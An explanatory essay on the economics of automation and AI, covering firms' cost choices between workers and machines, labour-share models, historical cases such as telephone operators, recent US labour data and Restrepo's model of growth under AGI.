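# The gradual replacement of human labour by machines: profit, robots and who stays in control

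## How a firm chooses between a worker and a machine

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people did before. British cotton mills mechanised spinning in the eighteenth century, American farms adopted reapers and then tractors, and factories later installed robots that weld and paint. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns from data to do tasks such as recognising images or writing text, has expanded the range of work machines can do at a price firms will pay.

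Economists and AI researchers disagree about where replacing human labour with machines leads. Some expect displaced workers to find new tasks, while others expect economic growth to stop depending on human labour. They also disagree about whether people would lose control of production once it no longer needs them. Some writers argue that this could happen through ordinary business decisions that each save a little money, even if no machine seeks power. Any answer has to begin with how a firm makes such a decision.

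### Tasks and their cost

Firms automate tasks, which are units of work within a job, such as loading a part or answering a query. A job disappears only when enough of its tasks are automated. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats tasks as the basic unit of production. In its example, making a shirt takes spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as design, accounting and sales, and people or machines can do each of these. The US Department of Labor's occupational database, O\*NET, lists 18,796 tasks for 1,016 occupations, or about 18.5 per occupation, according to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026).

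A firm that wants the lowest cost gives a task to a machine once the machine's cost per unit of output falls below the worker's. For example, a machine might cost 100,000, last five years and need 10,000 a year in upkeep. Spread over five years, the purchase costs 20,000 a year, so the machine costs 30,000 a year before interest. A worker who does the same task costs 45,000 a year. If each produces 15,000 units a year, a unit costs 3 by hand and 2 by machine, and the firm saves 15,000 a year by switching.

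A change in any of these numbers can reverse the result. A slower machine that makes only 10,000 units a year also costs 3 a unit, so it saves nothing. The saving also disappears where the worker costs only 30,000, so the same machine can be profitable in a rich country and lose money in a poor one. Interest at 6% on the money tied up in the machine, on average about half its price, adds about 3,000 a year to its cost. But a machine that can run through a second shift replaces two wages for little more than the cost of replacing one.

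### The last few per cent of a job

Now suppose that the machine matches the worker's output but needs an attendant to clear jams, who is paid the same wage of 45,000. With one attendant per machine, the firm pays 75,000 for output that used to cost 45,000. It saves money only when one attendant serves more than three machines.

| Machines per attendant | Yearly cost per machine, with its share of the attendant | Saving against a worker at 45,000 |
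|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | −30,000 |
| 2 | 52,500 | −7,500 |
| 3 | 45,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 41,250 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 34,500 | 10,500 |
| 40 | 31,125 | 13,875 |

The machine does nearly all the work in every row, but the rows differ in whether the firm can combine the little human work that each machine still needs into one person's day. If each machine needs help 3% of the time, one attendant could in principle look after about thirty machines, provided the calls do not all come at once and the attendant can reach each machine in time. If the remaining work arises without warning and needs somebody on the spot, the firm may still have to pay a full wage, which can make automation unprofitable.

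Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The Chinese company WeRide went from 10 vehicles per operator to 40 within a year, according to *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a report in the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen. WeRide's service in Saudi Arabia still had one operator for every three cars.

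The first increases in the number of machines per attendant save the most. In the table, going from one machine per attendant to four saves 33,750 per machine, while going from ten to forty saves only 3,375. Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) found the same pattern in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, using a cost model that drew on observations of working services and 27 expert interviews. Costs were highly sensitive to the ratio when each worker served few vehicles, but firms reached economies of scale fairly quickly.

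Robotaxi companies spend little on attendants, but rides are not yet cheap. The driver accounts for over half the cost of an ordinary taxi, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of the International Energy Agency's (IEA) yearly report on electric cars. Robotaxis avoid that cost but add those of sensors, computers, extra maintenance and control centres, and a trip still costs more than other ride-hailing in both China and the United States. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that robotaxis cost less to operate than taxis, but they modelled operating costs, whereas the IEA compared what riders pay. The advantage they found also depends heavily on how many miles each car covers and how much of the time it is in use. Elektroniktidningen reported that no robotaxi business was making a profit as of 2026.

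Remote advice is only part of the human work that remains. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises research by Kaplan and two co-authors on what happens to a taxi driver's other tasks once software does the driving. Some are split among several roles, others are combined into a new job, and the automated system also creates new work. Fleets still need cleaners, mechanics, field crews and customer support. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that moving from taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%.

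With AI, the last few per cent are expensive for another reason. Li and colleagues modelled a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for. More training data and larger models raise accuracy, but each gain costs more than the one before, and near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than good accuracy. The firm stops where the next improvement would cost more than the wages it would save, and people do the rest of the work. They applied the model to 420 tasks that involve visual inspection or recognition. A firm acting alone could profitably automate work accounting for only about 11% of the wages attached to those tasks, and most of the saving came from partial automation. That share rises sharply when one supplier builds the system and sells it to every firm, because many users then share the development cost, and less of the work is left to people. The 11% figure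 is therefore a poor guide to general-purpose models that many firms rent from the same supplier.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a formula for this choice. A worker costs *w* per task, AI costs *c*, and *k* measures how quickly integration gets harder as the firm automates more tasks. Leaving aside the effect of layoffs on customers' spending, which matters once firms compete, the firm minimises its costs by automating a share (*w* − *c*)/*k* of its tasks. With the 15,000 saving from the example and a *k* of 20,000, the firm automates three-quarters of its tasks. If *k* is 15,000 or less, it automates all of them.

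These calculations treat each task separately, which real firms cannot always do. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, several of which AI can carry out in a row. A step that a person would do better may still go to the machine if it falls in the middle of such a chain, because passing the work to a person and back adds costs. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which every part is essential and poor work on one part lowers the value of the whole. Automating one part changes the gain from automating the others, so a firm may hold off and then automate several parts at once, even when the technology has improved smoothly. While only some parts are automated, the worker can give more attention to the rest, and labour income can rise.

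When machines take over part of a job, how much workers benefit depends on demand. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if machines take 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans tests this idea in *The Last Ten Per Cent* using the example of lawyers. Software that reviews documents leaves a lawyer more time for strategy, and a cheaper service may attract more clients. But if the remaining work used to fill a tenth of the day, there must be ten times as much of it to keep every lawyer busy, through more cases or more care over each. If clients do not want that much more, firms need fewer lawyers.

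### What happens to demand for labour

When a machine takes over a task, people lose that work, which economists call displacement. Two other effects raise demand for labour. Cheaper output increases demand for the tasks that people still do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect. Technology also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage, an effect called reinstatement. Railways and factories, for example, created work for engineers, conductors and clerks. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, reflects the balance between displacement and reinstatement.

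The total wages employers pay equal the value they add multiplied by the labour share. Suppose an industry adds 100 in value and pays 60% of it to workers, for a wage bill of 60. If automation raises the value to 110 but cuts the share to 50%, the wage bill falls to 55, so workers as a group earn less even though the industry has grown. If the value had instead risen to 130 with the share at 50%, they would have earned 65.

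In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, tasks lie along a line of length one that ends at *N*. Machines do every task up to the point *I* and people do the rest, so the labour share is *N* − *I*. Automation always lowers the share by increasing *I*, and new tasks for people always raise it by increasing *N*. If *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.4, the share is 60%. Automation that increases *I* to 0.5 cuts the share to 50%, and new tasks that increase *N* to 1.1 bring it back to 60%.

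The productivity effect grows with the firm's saving. A machine that costs 44,000 a year displaces the 45,000 worker just as one that costs 10,000 does, but it barely lowers the cost of the product, so little new demand follows. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. Machines that only just pass the firm's cost test are the most likely to leave workers worse off. Workers fared better when farming in the United States was mechanised. Labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, but industry absorbed more workers and its own labour share rose. The two economists find, however, that new tasks have offset less of the displacement since the late 1980s.

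A machine substitutes for workers when it does their task, and complements them when it does a related task and so makes theirs more valuable. British cotton weavers experienced both. The MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) describes how mechanised spinning first benefited weavers by making yarn cheap, and how factory looms then took over weaving and drove down handloom weavers' pay. *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) adds that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries.

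In a model of the whole economy in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), better AI raises wages if the ease of substituting AI for labour is below a threshold, and lowers them if it is above. Yango places the threshold well above standard estimates of that ease of substitution. But those estimates come from past data, and the true figure could rise if AI becomes able to do more of what people do.

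### Ricardo on machinery

The classic early statement of the worry that machines harm workers is in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, by the English economist David Ricardo. He had believed that machinery helped every class, since the capital it saved would employ the same workers elsewhere. In "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition in 1821, he withdrew that opinion with regard to workers.

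Ricardo used a numerical example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay workers each year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine, so the year's output is a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. The capitalist's wealth is intact and the £2,000 profit is still available to spend, but only £5,500 remains to pay workers the following year. If the machine keeps yielding the same profit, the capitalist has no reason to mind that total output has halved. Ricardo concluded that the labourers' belief that machinery often harms them "is not founded on prejudice and error".

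The MIT Stone Center attributes this change of mind to the collapse of the weavers' living standards, which Acemoglu and Johnson call only a likely cause. Ricardo never mentions weavers in the chapter. He also qualified his argument, writing that inventions arrive gradually and that owners may save their extra gains and hire again. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would go abroad, and all its demand for labour would go with it. He wrote that machines and labour are "in constant competition" and that a firm often cannot use the machine until wages rise. Similarly, the firm in the example above gains nothing by using the machine to replace a worker who costs 30,000.

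His defence of machinery rested partly on the premise that it "cannot be worked without the assistance of men". If machines no longer needed that assistance, people could keep control of production only through something other than their labour.

### Three senses of control

Control over a machine can mean legally owning it, making the decisions, or being able in practice to stop or redirect it. A person can have one of these without the others, and economists distinguished the first two long before modern AI. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. They argued that when a subordinate gains real authority, the subordinate shows more initiative and the superior loses some control. They were writing about people in firms,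 but an owner who cannot follow what a machine is doing is in much the same position as that superior.

A Waymo car separates all three senses. The company runs the fleet as its own. Waymo says the driving software makes the decisions on the road and can use or reject advice from remote assistants. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company told a US senator that its staff do not drive the cars remotely. In rare cases, some of them could move a stopped car forward at two miles an hour, but they had never done so on the road in US service. The company's managers and the authorities that approve the service city by city can halt it.

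Keeping an attendant who can step in also costs money, and the firm wants to spread that attendant's wage over more machines. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Bastani and Cachon, who found that as AI becomes more reliable, giving people enough incentive to oversee it well becomes prohibitively expensive.

There are four main views on how losing work to machines affects human control. Some people expect displaced workers to find new tasks, so they foresee no lasting loss of work and no loss of control as a result. Others expect growth to stop needing human labour and think income will come to depend on owning machines, which leaves open who will run them. A third group expects competition to pass control to machines, because firms that delegate decisions to them outdo firms that do not. They think people will lose control of decisions first and then the ability to stop the machines,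 though people may remain the legal owners throughout. Their opponents think human owners and governments will keep control of decisions, the ability to stop the machines and legal ownership, so people who lose their work will lose power to other people.

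## The view that displaced workers move to new tasks

Machines have taken over much of the work in farming, textiles, mining and manufacturing, but most working-age adults still have jobs. Economists such as Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and David Autor attribute this to new kinds of work, for example in medicine, software, finance and personal care. They describe a race between automation and new tasks, in which new tasks have so far kept most people in work. The race affects control as well as pay, because employers who need workers have to bargain with them, and workers who can refuse to work have some influence over what firms do.

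### How new work draws people back

When a firm installs a machine and lays off the people it replaces, they look for other jobs, so employers elsewhere can fill vacancies more easily and may offer lower pay. Lower pay makes the next machine less attractive. It also makes some new uses of labour profitable, which Acemoglu and Restrepo expect firms to develop. Cheaper products also raise demand for labour, through the productivity effect. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who doubt that this is enough, call the wage adjustment a key self-correcting channel in Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework.

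Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) suggest in *New Frontiers* that a new specialty may pay more at first because few people have the expertise it needs. But these steps do not guarantee that the people who lost the old task will get the new one, or determine what they will earn when they return to work.

### What happens to each group's pay

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, calculated how AI would change the pay of three groups of workers. Their model economy has one sector that makes AI and another that makes everything else, called final goods. Replaceable workers, such as customer service agents, translators and routine coders, do tasks that AI can do equally well, though some can also help build AI. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers and software architects, build AI and also work for other firms. Final-goods workers, such as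 nurses, teachers and managers, neither build AI nor compete with it.

Once AI becomes productive enough, firms start to buy it instead of employing replaceable workers. From then on, a replaceable worker cannot earn more than the price of the AI that does the same task, and that price falls relative to other goods as AI improves. Complementary workers' pay rises faster than total output because AI makers and other firms compete to hire them. Final-goods workers' pay rises at the same rate as total output.

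The figures in the table come from Jackson and Kanik's formulas, using the settings in their illustration. The three groups are equally large and contribute equally to final goods, and AI makers spend half their wage bill on replaceable workers. AI productivity, *A*, measures how much AI a given team can produce. Firms start to buy AI when *A* reaches 2, and pay and output are set to 100 at that point. While firms are switching to AI, complementary workers earn (*A*/2)² times as much as replaceable workers.

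| Stage | *A* | Total output | Replaceable workers' pay | Complementary workers' pay | Final-goods workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms start to buy AI | 2.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Some replaceable workers have moved to making AI | 3.0 | 105 | 65 | 146 | 105 |
| All replaceable workers have moved to making AI | 3.5 | 110 | 55 | 165 | 110 |
| Replaceable workers' pay recovers | 20.8 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 200 |

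When the switch is complete, output has grown by only 10% and replaceable workers have lost 45% of their pay. After that, their pay rises with output, but AI has to become another six times as productive before they earn what they did at the start. By then, complementary workers earn three times as much as they used to. If replaceable workers cannot help to build AI at all, the switch never finishes and their pay keeps falling.

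Retraining does not narrow the pay gap between translators and engineers in this model. If some translators become engineers, engineers' pay falls, but AI also becomes cheaper to make, so the remaining translators' pay falls too. The ratio between the two groups' pay depends only on how productive AI is and how much of each kind of labour AI makers use. People who retrain still gain, because they move to the better-paid group. Jackson and Kanik find that retraining leaves the ratio unchanged only while firms are switching to AI.

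The model assumes that everyone works at whatever wage the market sets, so it cannot predict unemployment. It also leaves out the invention of new tasks, apart from the work of building AI. It adds to Acemoglu and Restrepo's argument the warning that people can all find work again while many earn much less for a long time.

### Earlier waves of automation

Autor and colleagues built a database of new job titles that appeared between 1940 and 2018 and linked it to US census records and patents. They found that most current employment is in job specialties introduced since 1940. This shows how much work has changed, but it does not prove that new work made up for the work machines took over, since some new specialties may have replaced old ones.

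To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of patents with the tasks workers do in each occupation and the goods or services it provides. A patent for a letter-sorting machine, for instance, would resemble a postal clerk's tasks, so it probably describes automation. A patent for a better medical scanner would resemble what radiographers provide, and the scanner may create a need for new specialists. Inventions like the scanner, which they call augmentation, led to new work and raised employment and wages in the occupations concerned. Automation produced no new work and reduced demand for labour.

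Occupations that attract many patents may differ from others in ways that also affect their jobs, so Autor and colleagues used the changes in patenting that followed breakthrough inventions two decades earlier, and concluded that the effects were causal. They also found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly in the last four decades than in the four before, while the effect of augmentation has not grown, which they say "tentatively suggests automation may be pulling ahead". Up to 1980, new work was mostly in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. Since then it has been in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, so a factory worker who loses a job today is less likely to find new kinds of work at similar pay.

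National figures can also hide places where new work did not arrive. *Robots and Jobs*, by Acemoglu and Restrepo, compared US commuting zones, areas within which people live and commute, by how heavily their industries used robots. Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points, MIT News reported. Roughly 60% of adults have jobs, so 1,000 workers correspond to about 1,670 adults, and 0.2% of those is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. Wages fell by 0.42%, and about 400,000 jobs were lost in total, according to MIT Sloan. That is well under 1% of US employment.

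The estimates changed as the research progressed. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), reported a loss of 5.6 local jobs per robot. The finding that robots reduced local employment is more certain than the size of the loss. The commuting zones that later used the most robots had developed much like the others before 1990, and the effect of robots was distinct from those of imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and other information technology. But comparing areas cannot by itself establish the national effect, because buyers elsewhere may spend what they save on cheaper goods in ways that create jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo cautioned that net effects are hard to measure. Their results do show that new tasks had not made up for the losses in the most affected areas by the end of the period studied.

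The best evidence that people find new tasks comes from telephone operators. In 1920 operators connected calls by hand, and this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T installed dial telephones and mechanical switches in more than half of the US network, usually converting a smaller city all at once. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these conversions to study 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which converted by 1940. They took the conversion dates from AT&T's archives and thousands of local newspaper articles, and compared each converted city before and after the change with cities that had not yet converted.

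The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city converted. Operators made up about 2% of employed women in that age group, but many held the job only briefly. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore estimate that the change may have closed an entry-level job to as many as 10% to 15% of young women in some cohorts.

Yet young women who reached working age later were as likely to have a job as before. They became typists and secretaries, or took lower-paid jobs such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that local wages ended up much lower, though they had limited data on pay. They also found that dial telephones did little to raise productivity, so cheaper calls could not explain the recovery in employment. Most of the extra secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross read this as support for Acemoglu and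 Restrepo's prediction that firms find new uses for labour when automation makes it plentiful.

The women already working as operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next using family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch, since many women changed their names when they married. They compared operators with women in other jobs who lived nearby and were in the same age range and family situation. Ten years later, operators in converted cities were about 9 percentage points less likely to be doing the same job than operators elsewhere, and those aged 26 or over were 14 points less likely. Only about one in a hundred moved to another job in the telephone industry because of the change. Some, especially older women, stopped working, and those who kept working were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

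Recovery also depended on the local economy. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the loss of operators' jobs tended to outweigh new work in cities that relied on manufacturing, which hired fewer young women, and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand. The case is a limited guide to the effects of AI because one occupation disappeared while offices were hiring, and no machine could yet do the jobs that replaced it. If AI takes over tasks in many occupations at once, displaced workers will have fewer unaffected employers to move to.

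### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

The effect of AI is harder to isolate than that of dial telephones, which arrived city by city. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought the current generation of AI to the public, became available everywhere in the United States at once in November 2022. Researchers therefore compare occupations, industries or periods, and anything else that changed at the same time can distort the results.

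In November 2026 the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than earlier growth would have produced, according to research reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, projected from growth between 2005 and 2019 that there would be about 33.4 million, but the actual number was about 31.9 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to workers never being hired, rather than to layoffs.

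Other figures are consistent with this. Corporate layoffs were lower than a year earlier, but the average job search took 27 weeks, the longest in more than a decade outside the pandemic, according to Mint's *I talked to job Seekers in all 50 states*. Neither figure shows that AI is the cause. The 1.5 million is the gap between a trend line and the actual number, so it includes the effect of everything that slowed hiring. The researchers named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The fall also began in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, which is early for AI to have been the main reason.

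The data on entry-level jobs come closer to separating AI's effect from that of the general slowdown. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Higher interest rates could produce the same difference only if they discouraged the hiring of beginners more in industries that use AI. That is possible, because some of those industries may have hired unusually many beginners in 2021 and 2022. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors as an early sign that the current wave of automation affects entry-level workers most.

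Graduates have had more trouble finding work too. Unemployment among recent US graduates is more than 5% and, for the first time in over three decades, higher than for the workforce as a whole, according to the call for papers on *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates* from the Russell Sage Foundation's journal. The call also cites an older cause, which is that the number of graduates has grown faster than the number of highly skilled jobs. For decades, about 40% of recent graduates have worked in jobs that do not require a degree. This problem began before AI, though AI may have made it worse.

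Another approach is to track employment in the occupations that AI seems likely to affect. In November 2024 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 such occupations, which account for about 10 million jobs. Boesler reported in *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* that employment in them fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Customer service representatives lost about 130,000 jobs, or 4.8%. The list includes medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast because healthcare is growing. Employment in the other 17 occupations fell by 1.6%, the second annual fall in a row.

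The bureau chose the occupations before it had the 2025 figures, so it could not have picked them for their losses that year. But some had probably been shrinking for other reasons. The number of broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys fell by 20.8% between May 2022 and May 2025, and they had faced competition from streaming and podcasts long before AI could imitate a voice. The bureau described the list as a set of examples rather than a definitive one.

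Pay may have changed more than the number of jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) grouped 321 occupations by how much people use AI in them, based on records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. After 2023, they found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in high-use occupations than in low-use ones, but found no detectable effect on employment. The loss was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, while the highest earners had no measurable loss. They estimated the total loss at 28 billion dollars a year for 5.8 million workers, or about 4,800 dollars each.

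This fits Jackson and Kanik's model, in which replaceable workers stay employed for less pay. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, use a method that removes lasting differences between occupations and changes that affect every occupation equally. It cannot remove a change that affected high-use occupations after 2023 for reasons other than AI. If pay in low-wage service jobs had grown unusually fast during the pandemic and then slowed, their method would count the slowdown as an effect of AI. Records from one company's model are also an imperfect measure of how much a whole occupation uses AI.

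The finding on employment need not contradict the figures for entry-level work. Employment in an occupation can stay the same for several years while employers hire fewer beginners, as long as experienced workers stay in their jobs. Studies of whole occupations would then miss the change, which would appear first in job postings and longer job searches.

New tasks are harder to count than lost ones. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* (2026) describes how official data can miss jobs that emerge from new technologies. Autor and colleagues needed eight decades of records to trace new specialties. If AI is creating tasks for people, the figures for 2026 probably understate them, so the losses will look larger than the gains even if they are not.

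There is also no way yet to measure how many people will have to change occupation. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey, expect that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers may still have to change occupation, or between 6 and 16 million depending on how fast firms automate. Only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential such as a licence or certificate. Even on this optimistic forecast, the new jobs may often go to different people from those who lost work, as happened with telephone operators.

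### Whether people keep an advantage

Displaced workers find new tasks only if they can do something better or more cheaply than a machine. Young women who might have become telephone operators could work as typists because no machine could take dictation. But an AI program that replaces a customer service agent may also be able to do the drafting and scheduling that the agent would have moved to. Autor and colleagues leave open whether AI will automate tasks across a growing range of occupations faster than it creates new specialties.

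One answer is that people can keep a comparative advantage even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 10 contracts or answer 100 calls in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer 50 calls. In the time it takes each of them to draft one contract, the AI system could answer 10 calls and the person could answer 50. If there is not enough AI to do all the work, it makes sense to use AI for contracts and people for calls.

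But this does not guarantee good pay. The person answers half as many calls an hour as the AI system, so no employer will pay the person more than half of what an hour of AI costs. If an hour of AI costs 100, the person can earn at most 50 an hour, and if the price falls to 2, at most 1. Replaceable workers in Jackson and Kanik's model are in the same position. How far people's pay would fall therefore depends on whether AI remains scarce. Restrepo has modelled the extreme case, an economy in which AI can do every task.

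Defenders of the view reply that demand and institutions also create work for people. Autor and colleagues found that new work appears when demand for an occupation's services rises, such as when the population changes, and slows when demand falls, as it did in occupations facing competition from Chinese imports. Such work does not always involve much technology. The number of medical secretaries, for example, is growing even though the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the occupation as one that AI is likely to affect.

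Layoffs can reduce demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that displaced workers spend less, which reduces the sales that firms need before they hire again. They find that falling wages can delay but not prevent the point at which firms automate more than is good for them collectively. Their argument is consistent with what happened to telephone operators' jobs during the Depression, when weak demand left fewer new openings.

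According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, argues that the government should put full employment ahead of cash payments to people who lose their jobs. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, where needs are unmet. He expects a tight labour market to give workers more job offers and so more power to demand better pay and conditions.

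Jackson and Kanik show that there could be enough money to compensate replaceable workers, because total output rises as their pay falls. On the table's figures, a tax of about 27% on complementary workers would restore replaceable workers' old pay once they had all moved to making AI. Complementary workers would still have 120, compared with 100 at the start. The tax would be 24% at the earlier stage, where *A* is 3, and zero once replaceable workers' pay had recovered. These calculations assume people work just as much when taxes rise, which makes the transfer look easier than it would be.

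Retraining has a weaker record. TRT Haber's *ABD'de yapay zeka kaynaklı istihdam kaybı rekor seviyeye ulaştı* cites Brookings Institution research that found no statistically significant rise in participants' employment or earnings from US federal training programmes over the past 60 years. RAISE US, backed by Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, is running pilot programmes in four states and will judge them by whether participants find and keep jobs. Autor, who sits on its advisory board, concludes from the jobs the United States lost to Chinese competition that telling people to find a new job is not enough as a policy.

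Government-created jobs would keep people in work but change where workers' power comes from. A firm that cannot run without its workers has to bargain with them. A carer paid from a tax on AI profits has a job for as long as the government chooses to collect the tax and spend it on care, so the carer's security depends on who controls the government.

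## The view that growth will stop needing human labour

People keep well-paid work only while they can do something that machines cannot do cheaply. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, who worked out with Acemoglu how new tasks can offset automation, considers what would happen if machines could do every task cheaply. He concludes that people could go on working, and might even earn more than before, but growth would come to depend on machines alone.

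Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, each with a finite amount of compute, the computing capacity that runs AI systems. He calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that others define differently. He also assumes that compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing without an upper bound.

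The premise about AGI concerns what machines could do with enough compute, and some of that work might never be worth automating. The premise covers physical work, for which Restrepo counts the energy that machines use as part of compute. How soon robots could do that work is a separate question. The premise also covers work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that is always available, knows its patient perfectly and never tires, and doubts that many people would insist on a human instead.

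In *Discussion*, their response to his conference paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute could replace people in all work. They point out that people watch sport because other people are competing, so no amount of compute would replace the athletes. But they also show that this exception hardly affects the conclusion, because growth can continue without limit as long as AI can do enough kinds of work to sustain it, even if people keep the rest.

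### Why machines end up doing all the essential work

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if, as output grows without limit, either the amount of that work must also grow without limit or an extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed as output grows, without an extra unit becoming ever more valuable. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics, though he notes that the boundary will depend on what people want in future.

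An economy that makes only meals shows how the argument works. Each meal needs one unit of farming and one of cooking, so both are bottlenecks. Each of the economy's 100 people can do one unit of either. Without machines, 50 people farm, 50 cook, and they make 50 meals. Then AI becomes able to do both jobs, using 1 unit of compute for a unit of farming and 4 for a unit of cooking.

People now have a comparative advantage in cooking, because a human cook saves four units of compute and a human farmer saves only one. With 100 units of compute, the best arrangement is for machines to do all the farming and people all the cooking, which makes 100 meals. With 600 units, the same arrangement would still make only 100 meals and leave 500 units idle, so machines should cook too. If machines use 200 units for farming and 400 for cooking, they and the human cooks make 200 meals.

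When only people work on a bottleneck, the amount of that work stays fixed while everything else grows. Its value therefore rises until using compute for it is worthwhile. Only supplementary work, which growth does not depend on, can remain exclusively human.

This result is consistent with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which does not require people and machines to do entirely different work. In Ricardo's case of two countries trading two goods, at least one country specialises, and if the other is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. In Restrepo's economy, AI corresponds to the large country, while the people in the example specialise in cooking.

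### What people would earn

Before AGI, people and machines make each other more productive. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, output depends on the sum of human and machine contributions. Suppose a meal takes 5 units of compute when machines do all the work, and a cook saves 4 of them. Then 100 cooks are equivalent to 400 extra units, and an economy with *Q* units of compute makes (*Q* + 400)/5 meals.

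Restrepo shows that the same pattern holds for any economy with constant returns to scale, in which doubling every input doubles output. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Y* is output, *A* is the output from one unit of compute, and *H* is human skill measured in compute. To calculate *H*, Restrepo counts each person at the compute needed to replicate the most demanding task that person can do. In the meal economy, *A* is one-fifth and *H* is 400.

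Each person therefore adds four-fifths of a meal to output. No employer would pay more than that, because 4 units of compute would do the same work for the same price. Competition between employers stops pay from falling below that amount.

| Compute | Meals produced | Pay per person, in meals | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 600 | 200 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 9,600 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 4% |
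| 99,600 | 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.4% |

Pay is higher than it was without AI, but it does not rise further as output grows. The labour share tends to zero because all further growth comes from compute and goes to its owners.

Supplementary work does not escape this limit. Workers who do it earn less than it would cost to replace them with compute, because otherwise firms would replace them. Firms leave the work to people because so many can do it that pay is too low to justify automation. *Fortune* covered the paper under the headline *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which is stronger than Restrepo's own statement that much of today's work "may never be automated". Supplementary work is still worth automating if compute is cheap enough. Customer support is one of his examples, and the number of Americans who do it is already falling.

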